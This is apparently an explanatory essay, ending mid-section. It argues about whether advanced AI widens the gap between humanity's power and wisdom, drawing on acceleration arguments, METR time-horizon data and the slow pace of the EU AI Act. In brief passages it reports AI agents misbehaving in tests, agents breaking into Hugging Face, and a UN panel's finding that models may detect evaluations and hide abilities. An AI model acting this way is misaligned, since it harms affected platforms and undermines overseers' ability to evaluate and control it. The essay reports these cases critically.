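# Why advanced AI is argued to widen the gap between power and wisdom

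## What the claim says and how a gap could widen

The wisdom gap is the shortfall of human wisdom relative to the power it must govern. The idea took shape in the nuclear age, well before modern artificial intelligence (AI). Many writers on AI now argue that advanced systems will widen the gap, because they will expand what humanity can do faster than they improve its choices. The argument does not depend on AI systems rebelling, since people could do great harm with systems that work exactly as intended if they chose badly or could not agree.

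The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of the claim in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* He argued that industrial growth had been fairly safe until the early twentieth century because it had room to expand into new territory and ever larger political units that could absorb the tensions it caused. He thought this room was running out, and that by 1980 explosives would be too powerful for a small world of unstable states. The astronomer Carl Sagan stated the general claim in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He wrote that many modern dangers come from science and technology, but more fundamentally arise "because we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise."

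An obvious reply is that humanity survived past 1980. Sagan considered this objection in *Billions and Billions* (1997), noting that every generation thinks its problems are unique and possibly fatal, yet every generation so far has survived. He called the point a useful counterweight but thought it had lost most of its force, since people with hand axes and fire could not have altered the global environment. He is right that surviving with weak technology is little evidence that humanity can survive with strong technology, though the decades it has survived with nuclear weapons are some evidence.

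People who build AI now write in similar terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* carried the passage in January 2026. Amodei writes of maturity rather than wisdom, and elsewhere in the essay he calls the odds good if people act decisively and carefully.

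Anthropic makes a related admission in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have. It writes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and closer attention to whether AI systems have moral status. But it also expects that AI, if people keep it safe and under oversight, can help civilization become wiser, which would tend to narrow the gap. Because Anthropic sells AI, it has some interest in people believing that its product is immensely powerful, so these statements are better evidence that the idea has reached AI developers than that it is true.

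### Power, wisdom and the gap

In this argument, power is the ability to bring about large effects, whether good or bad. Vaccine programmes and nuclear arsenals both provide it. Wisdom is the ability of people and institutions to judge what is worth doing, foresee consequences and act together on that judgment.

A society can know a good deal about what is coming and still fall short of wisdom in this sense, because it lacks other parts of wisdom. In December 1985 Sagan told the US Congress that at the existing rate of fossil fuel use the Earth would warm by several degrees Celsius by the middle to the end of the twenty-first century. He added that a remedy would require nations to trade benefits and suffering with one another, and that the necessary international goodwill did not exist.

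Because the definition concerns people and institutions, a clever AI adviser adds to wisdom only to the extent that it helps people judge or cooperate better. Wisdom should also be assessed separately from results. If every disaster counts as proof of too little wisdom, the claim of a dangerous gap becomes true by definition and can't be tested against evidence.

### How developers make AI models and agents

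Most of the AI at issue consists of large language models and their relatives. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Grammar, facts, programming languages and patterns of reasoning all help with prediction, so the model learns a good deal of each. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences between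 answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and Amodei compares the process more to growing something than to building it.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools and set to work in a loop towards a goal someone has given it. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command to a computer, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks its next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. A model that behaves well in conversation does not necessarily behave well as an agent. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that agents' misbehaviour in tests came largely from the pre-trained model, and that post-training had not discouraged it enough. Most of the relevant training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chat. Yet Anthropic's longer account of the work reports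 that training on a small set of chats, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate of such misbehaviour to zero. This surprised the researchers, because the test required the model to use tools on its own and the training did not.

AI agents could increase power because software is easy to copy. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, but a company that has trained one model can run many copies of it at once. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

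### Three claims that need separate evidence

When people say that AI will widen the gap, they may mean that wisdom grows more slowly than power, that the gap will be larger with AI than without it, or that the gap is large enough to be dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The oldest of these claims is that wisdom has grown more slowly than power. Geoff Mulgan and Rufus Pollock infer this from growing crises in climate and mental health in *Bridging the Wisdom Gap* (2020), which Second Renaissance quotes. The inference is weak, because such crises could also occur if wisdom had grown quickly from a very low start. Pollock argued separately that computing had become a million times cheaper since 1985, while people's emotional and spiritual maturity had barely developed in a few hundred thousand years. The claim about maturity is more plausible for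 individual minds than for institutions. Sagan complained that the scholars of ancient Alexandria questioned the permanence of the stars but never the justice of slavery. Governments have since outlawed slavery nearly everywhere, so moral understanding does advance and societies do act on it, though this took about two thousand years.

Even if wisdom has always lagged behind power, it does not follow that AI widens the gap. Wei Dai (2019) argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on right answers to philosophical questions that people find very hard. In the discussion below the essay that year, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noticed that he had conflated two claims. The first was that technology will progress faster than philosophy, and the second was that the gap between them will grow faster than it would have without AI. Shah thought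 the second was the relevant one, and supporting it requires showing that AI helps technology more than it helps philosophy. He suspected that the gap might even shrink, though he called his intuitions fragile. His distinction applies equally to wisdom in general, so the common argument that lists the failures of present institutions does not show that AI will widen the gap.

Whether a gap is dangerous depends on its size, so showing that it is growing is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about a related gap, between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. It defines the gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), so G grows when capability rises faster than control. But safeguards may still have an adequate margin while G grows, and a constant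 G may already be unsafe. Control in this sense is narrower than wisdom, since people could have perfect control over an AI system and still use it foolishly, but the same reasoning applies to both. To show that the gap between power and wisdom is dangerous, one needs some account of how much wisdom a given amount of power requires.

### An example with growth rates

Simple arithmetic makes the claims easier to tell apart. Suppose power grows continuously at a rate *p* and wisdom at a rate *w*. After *t* years, power has multiplied by e^(pt) and wisdom by e^(wt), so the ratio of power to wisdom has multiplied by e^((p − w)t). The rates below are invented, and neither power nor wisdom has an agreed unit.

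Suppose power grows at 3% a year and wisdom at 1%. Over a century, power grows about 20-fold, wisdom about 2.7-fold, and their ratio about 7.4-fold. Now suppose AI makes power grow ten times as fast, roughly in line with Amodei's expectation of something like a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade. The ratio then depends on how much AI also speeds up the growth of wisdom.

| Case | Power, per year | Wisdom, per year | Years | Growth of the ratio |
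|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1% | 100 | 7.4-fold |
| No AI | 3% | 1% | 10 | 1.2-fold |
| AI speeds both tenfold | 30% | 10% | 10 | 7.4-fold |
| AI speeds power tenfold, wisdom threefold | 30% | 3% | 10 | 15-fold |
| AI speeds power tenfold, wisdom thirtyfold | 30% | 30% | 10 | none |

If AI makes both power and wisdom grow ten times faster, a century of widening fits into a decade. At the end of that decade, the ratio of power to wisdom is 7.4 times its starting value, compared with 1.2 times without AI. But at the same level of technology, the ratio is the same with or without AI. By the time power has grown 20-fold, wisdom has grown 2.7-fold in either case, and AI only makes this happen sooner. Anyone who argues that an even speed-up is still harmful therefore has to identify something that still moves at its usual pace. One answer is asymmetric acceleration, in which technical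 change speeds up while human thought, learning and institutions do not.

When AI speeds up power tenfold and wisdom only threefold, the ratio grows about 15-fold in the decade and is higher than in the world without AI on either comparison. The opposite outcome is possible, but it would take a much larger speed-up in wisdom. Wisdom would have to grow 28% a year, a 28-fold speed-up, just to keep the ratio from rising faster per year than before. To stop the ratio from rising at all, wisdom would need the thirtyfold speed-up in the last row. So AI could greatly improve human judgment and the gap could still widen faster than before.

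Nobody knows at what ratio of power to wisdom the danger begins, or whether there is a single threshold. If the danger began at 100 times the present ratio, the world without AI would get there in about 230 years, the world in which AI speeds up both tenfold in 23, and the world with the uneven speed-up in 17. If the danger began at or below the present ratio, the gap would already be dangerous and acceleration would make it worse.

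It also matters whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. If power starts at twice the level of wisdom and both grow at 3% a year, the ratio stays at two while the difference grows about 19-fold in a century, so analysts could disagree about whether the gap is widening. A difference makes sense only if both quantities have the same unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki concede that there is no agreed measure of capability or of control, let alone a common one. A ratio can be tracked over time without a shared unit, but it still needs a scale on which "twice as wise" means something. The example also leaves out the effects of power and wisdom on each other. Technical power produced printing, satellites and climate models, which improved foresight, and a society that governs itself badly may lose the means to do research.

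### The reasons for expecting AI to widen it

Writers who expect AI to widen the gap give several reasons, some about power and others about wisdom. Faster technical change leaves less time for each decision, and faster machines don't make people deliberate faster. Lawmakers and regulators have had several years to respond to AI, and their record is a guide to how far institutions lag. AI systems that do AI research could make power grow faster. Training works best where results are easy to check, which favours mathematics and programming over strategy and ethics. AI also raises philosophical questions, some of which people may have to act on before philosophers have answered them. People who let AI think for them may become worse at thinking for themselves, so wisdom could fall while power rises. Large amounts of false or manipulative content could make it harder for the public to learn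 what is true and make good collective decisions. A few company heads and officials make many of the consequential decisions about AI, and they may not benefit from the wisdom of others. If very many people gain destructive capabilities, safety will depend on the least careful among them.

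## How faster technical change shortens the time to decide

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will speed up technical progress much more than it speeds up how people think and make decisions. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technical progress within a decade, while people go on thinking, learning and negotiating at roughly their present speed.

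### How a century of progress could fit into a decade

The argument starts from research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into research. MacAskill and Moorhouse informally measure AI's contribution by how many remote human researchers it would take to replace it. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. For AI, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply these trends to estimate that companies can run about 25 times as many copies of a near-frontier model each year, before counting any improvement in the models themselves.

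These rates are rough. The cost trend is based partly on prices. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens (short fragments of text) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Growth in the computation that developers use in training also supports the trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse put this growth at 4.5-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

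A quantity that grows 25-fold a year can be negligible for a long time and then suddenly dominate. Suppose human research effort starts at 100 units and grows 4% a year, while AI effort starts at 1 unit and grows 25-fold a year. Total effort rises from 101 units to 129 after one year, about 730 after two, and about 15,700 after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI effort will probably match human effort within two decades and could well do so within one. Total research effort would then grow at roughly the AI rate instead of 4%.

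More effort does not bring an equal increase in progress, and they allow for two reasons why. Easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more work. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts. Economists often write this as

g = cR^λ / A^β

where g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and c is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 represents duplication, and a positive β represents the growing difficulty of discovery. If λ were one half, going ten times faster from today's level would take a hundred times the effort, and still more as A rose. With a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year.

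Their conservative scenario exceeds this. In it, training runs stop growing for lack of electrical power just as AI matches human researchers, and AI gives no self-sustaining boost to AI research. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model yields more than three hundred years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they also consider requiring 10,000-fold growth over the decade. Growth of about 2.5-fold a year would be enough, so the conclusion holds even if the growth rates are far off. It depends more on the assumption that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else that research needs.

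### Asymmetric acceleration

To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to dissuade his submarine's captain, who wrongly believes war has begun, from launching a nuclear torpedo.

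There is some evidence that the extra days mattered in 1962. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the deliberations and later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." This is one participant's view of something that didn't happen, but it fits the history. Many of the president's advisers leaned towards air strikes on the first day, and the group settled on a naval blockade only after several days of argument.

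The compressed century is less convincing on how often such crises would occur. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would contain more than one nuclear close call a year. This assumes that the number of close calls depends on how much technical and political change takes place. If it depends instead on how long missiles stand on alert, as it may for false alarms in warning systems, then a nuclear age a tenth as long would have fewer close calls.

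If everything ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, Kennedy could deliberate as much in 20 minutes as he did in the original hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but their argument assumes that technical change would speed up more than human thought and conversation.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's second thought experiment, technology advances from 1925 to 2025 on its actual dates, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of an ordinary waking day. People would have far less time to understand each development before they had to respond to it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a major mistake would be more likely. For someone who has to decide, slowing down people has the same effect as speeding up technology. But the thought experiment assumes that technology doesn't need waking people to develop it, which would be true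 only if AI had taken over most of the work.

They argue that a fast century would bring particular difficulties, mostly because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, and that people should start preparing for them now. They don't claim that it would turn out worse than a slow one. Rapid progress could also cure diseases and make people much richer.

### The parts of a decision that stay slow

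AI can speed up some of the work of deciding, such as gathering evidence, drafting laws and comparing options, and good AI advisers might help with harder parts too. But other parts take time because decision-makers have to wait for events or other people.

A government learning by trial and error tries a policy, sees what happens and corrects it, but faster technical change doesn't make the consequences appear sooner. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer decades after exposure, so nobody could have learned this from a month's experience. If technology moved ten times faster, companies would spread a product much more widely before its first delayed harms appeared.

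Negotiation is slow because the parties have to consult people at home, test each other's promises and build trust. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit them. At the tenfold pace, those 13 years would contain 130 years of technical change.

Elections and official procedures follow fixed calendars. If technical change were ten times faster, a US president's four-year term would span forty years of change at the current pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine as a case in which procedure delayed a decision during an emergency. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly in part because the agency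 must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Officials could shorten or remove notice periods to decide faster, but outsiders use that time to prepare and object, so the decisions would be less well informed.

Generational change is probably the slowest part of how societies change their views. Many people form their moral and political convictions when young, and a new view often gains ground as younger people replace older ones. Between 1925 and 2025, several generations had time to take up or reject feminism, decolonisation and universal human rights. If the same technical change had taken a decade, most of the people in charge at the end would already have been adults at the start.

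Even a small part of a decision that cannot be shortened can matter a great deal. Suppose technology speeds up by a factor *a*, a share *f* of the decision's original length cannot be shortened, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor *s*. The amount of technical change during the decision is then multiplied by *a*(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). The table gives this multiplier for technology that moves ten times faster (*a* = 10).

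| Share of the decision that cannot shrink | Technical change during it, if AI speeds the rest tenfold | If the rest becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | same as before | none |
| 10% | 1.9 times | same as before |
| 25% | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 5 times |

Suppose a law used to take a year to pass, including three months of public consultation and debate that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the law would still take three months. If technology were changing ten times as fast, it would change as much in those three months as it once did in two and a half years. At that rate, decision-makers can keep up only if no more than a tenth of the original time is impossible to shorten. Legislation and treaties seem unlikely to meet that condition, though many decisions inside companies might.

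### How fast AI is improving

Measurements of AI models since early 2025 allow a partial check on the trends behind this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent METR fits a curve that can be written as

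p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It is a measure of difficulty. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task much faster than a person would.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, it fails too rarely for METR to locate its limit. The human times for those tasks are also uncertain, because when METR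 (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long ones and estimated the rest.

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or roughly threefold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold a year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the faster rate would take AI to tasks of a working month, about 160 hours, by spring 2027, and the slower rate by spring 2028. MacAskill and Moorhouse had extrapolated from the seven-month trend that AI could automate many month-long tasks sometime between 2028 and 2031. On this measure, progress has been at least as fast as they expected.

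METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities in the update are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on programming.

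METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it may come from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

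Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem, which is that some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This made part of the increase since GPT-4 easier to achieve. But difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes, so this doesn't explain the more recent gains.

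METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeeded without help on tasks that the company's researchers gave them. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed slightly more than half the time on the shorter tasks, months after METR had put a public model's 50% horizon at about twelve hours. But they did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their 23% horizon more than doubled in seven months.

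AI's abilities look less impressive when measured at higher reliability. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give lengths 33 and 41 times as great. Naam adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected. That record covers only four months at one company, and researchers may hand over harder work as models improve. But if agents often fail, people have to check and repair their work, and human speed then limits technical change as well.

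### Whether technology would outrun decisions

Research also needs laboratories, trial patients and factories, which could slow technology down. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so medicine could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly. They also argue that researchers with almost unlimited thinking available would choose their experiments far better, reuse old data and run simulations where they could, and that robots might eventually do much of the physical work.

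These replies make a large speed-up plausible, but they don't establish a tenfold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for slow experiments by raising the required research effort tenfold, which assumes that more thinking can make up for the delay, and sometimes it can't. If half of a drug project's time goes to thinking and half to a trial that nobody can hurry, instant thinking only doubles its pace. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and getting from fission to a bomb in 200 days would require building those plants ten times faster. Averaging across fields also hides differences that matter for the gap between power and wisdom, since a century of progress in pure mathematics adds less to people's power than a century of progress in weapons.

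Decision-makers will probably feel the pressure first in software, where a new capability needs little more than computers and can spread in days. In slower fields, the delays that hold back technology also give institutions time to respond. If a drug trial takes three years, for example, regulators have that time to consider the drug.

Institutions can also act much faster than usual in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over COVID-19. But legislators managed this by putting other work aside, which they could not do for ten emergencies at once. Fast decisions also leave less time for second thoughts like those that changed the American response to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Emergency powers would therefore help most if the hard decisions came one at a time, but MacAskill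 and Moorhouse expect them to come in rapid succession.

Making the same decisions in less time is more dangerous only if haste makes the decisions worse. Suppose people face ten decisions, each with a 2% chance of causing permanent disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18%, whether they make the decisions over a century or a decade. If haste raises the risk to 5% per decision, the total rises to about 40%. The argument also depends on some mistakes being permanent, because people can usually repair the others, though with some loss.

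MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several of the coming decisions to be hard to reverse, such as who owns resources beyond Earth and what rights digital minds have. Writers on AI use the term "lock-in" for when a decision or set of values becomes very hard to undo. Speed can also make an ordinary mistake permanent or long-lasting. A government can easily withdraw permission for a product that a few thousand people use, but it may find this nearly impossible once hospitals, banks and armies have rebuilt their work around it. If adoption speeds up tenfold but finding faults does not, more products will reach that stage before anyone knows what is wrong with them.

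## How quickly laws and institutions have followed AI so far

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described this trap in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

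The early ignorance is hard to avoid. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only as people build it into products, use it widely and organize social and economic life around it. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British Royal Commission studied cars early in the twentieth century and thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to cities and the air, they had built suburbs where residents needed a car.

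The pacing problem is that technology develops faster than the laws and norms that govern it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that people also describe Collingridge's dilemma in terms of pacing. In that dilemma, a technology's harms become clear only once the technology is hard to change. But either problem can occur without the other. A society can get stuck with a technology that develops slowly if the harms take decades to appear, and a fast-developing one may do little lasting damage if people can easily give it up.

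Roughly, a law arrives in time only if *k* + *l* < *e*, where *k* is the number of years after a technology's launch before a harm becomes clear, *l* is the number of years legislators then need to make and apply a law, and *e* is the number of years after launch before the technology is entrenched, meaning so widespread that changing it is very expensive. If the harm takes three years to become clear, the law takes five and entrenchment takes ten, the law arrives with two years to spare. If people adopt the technology twice as fast, it is entrenched after five years and the law comes three years late. Faster adoption may also reveal the harm sooner, but even if *k* halved, the law would be a year and a half late.

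Legislators can avoid waiting for *k* by acting before the harms are clear. The European Union tried this with AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk, including screening job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan.

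This scheme suits a product with one purpose, but not a general-purpose model that can write poems, sort job applications and search for security flaws. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. EU governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT had made the need for them clear. Because the EU started early, it had to guess which kind of AI would need rules, and its first guess left out the most important kind. Slow law-making helped in this case, because legislators could easily correct the omission while the law was unfinished.

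| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Eight bans take effect | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin | 80 |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI inside regulated products | 88 |

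If METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, they would double about 9 times in the 64 months from the proposal to the enforcement powers, growing about 500-fold. If they doubled every four months, they would double 16 times and grow about 65,000-fold. The comparison is only an illustration, because these results are so far apart and neither rate held for the whole period. An AI that can do tasks twice as long also isn't twice as powerful or twice as hard to regulate. Much of the Act applies to new models without being rewritten. For example, providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators' knowledge goes out of date faster than the text, because a test that revealed a dangerous ability in one model may be useless for the next.

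Legislators spent only the first 40 of those months making the law. They set aside the other 24 as a transition, so that companies and regulators could prepare. In the second year, providers of general-purpose models already had legal duties, but the Commission could not yet investigate them, order corrections or impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The law still had some effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed a voluntary code for showing that they complied, though Meta had not, and X had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

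The high-risk duties fell further behind. They were due to begin in August 2026, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. The Commission justified the delay partly by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft form that some users of high-risk systems must fill in from December 2027. Collingridge's dilemma explains little of this, since the Commission had named hiring and credit scoring as risky in 2021 and the time after that went on negotiation, standards and paperwork.

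The Omnibus also contains one of the EU's quickest responses to AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexually explicit images that people had made with its Grok tool, possibly including child sexual abuse material, appeared on the platform. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the investigation opened, the AI Act bans systems that generate such material or other sexual content without consent. This decision was easier than most decisions about AI are likely to be, because the harm was obvious, few people would defend the product, and legislators could attach the ban to an amending law already under negotiation.

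### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, used its new powers within four weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of formal information requests that the office sent on 29 August 2026. One group went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It can also demand changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

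In July, shortly before the Commission gained its powers, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Four months is short compared with air accident investigations, which often take more than a year. But AI developers may replace a model before regulators finish asking about it, while airlines fly the same aircraft for decades.

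The AI Office also has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the work and that the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Without it, the Commission lacks the knowledge to use its legal power over the technology well.

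### Faster and slower governments

American states have moved faster than the EU, with narrower laws. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026, about a year after its introduction. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The process took almost two years if counted from the introduction of a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law that forbids employers to use AI in discriminatory ways took effect in January 2026, about 17 months after the governor signed it.

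These laws show that democracies can take less than 64 months. The California and New York laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and such rules take less negotiation than rules about what companies may do. Disclosure also shortens *k* because regulators and the public learn of problems sooner, but somebody still has to act on what they learn.

The United Kingdom has been slower. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election that July, but the government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no bill to introduce the rules.

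International rules are further off. Uuk reports that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the US midterm elections have made one more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said an agreement would take time.

### What the UN's scientific panel found

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and other experts to assess the evidence on AI. The United Nations published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. The panel writes that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late to be useful.

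This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the panel adds reasons why evidence about AI is unusually slow to arrive and hard to trust. Models now score almost perfectly on many tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A model may also have memorised the answers from its training data. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and could hide abilities they would use elsewhere. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results those companies share. The panel's own evidence also dated quickly. It reports that AI agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours, but warns that models have improved since and that readers should treat the result as a minimum.

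The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. Most come from companies, and few people have measured whether they work. Some include no way to measure their effects, and others record only what went into them. They may still work, but a government choosing among them has little evidence to guide it. The panel adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in AI, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing it.

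The panel has been fairly quick by UN standards, publishing a first assessment within about a year of its creation. It plans a full report in 2027 and shorter briefs in between. But it cannot make rules, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

### The reply that adoption is slow

All this matters less if AI changes society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's transformative effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that this doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They wrote it soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and they told readers disappointed with that model not to treat this as evidence for their view.

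Their argument divides a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method or a more capable model, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the first three stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and efforts to persuade law firms to adopt the tool. The fourth stage might include changes to how the firms train junior lawyers and charge clients.

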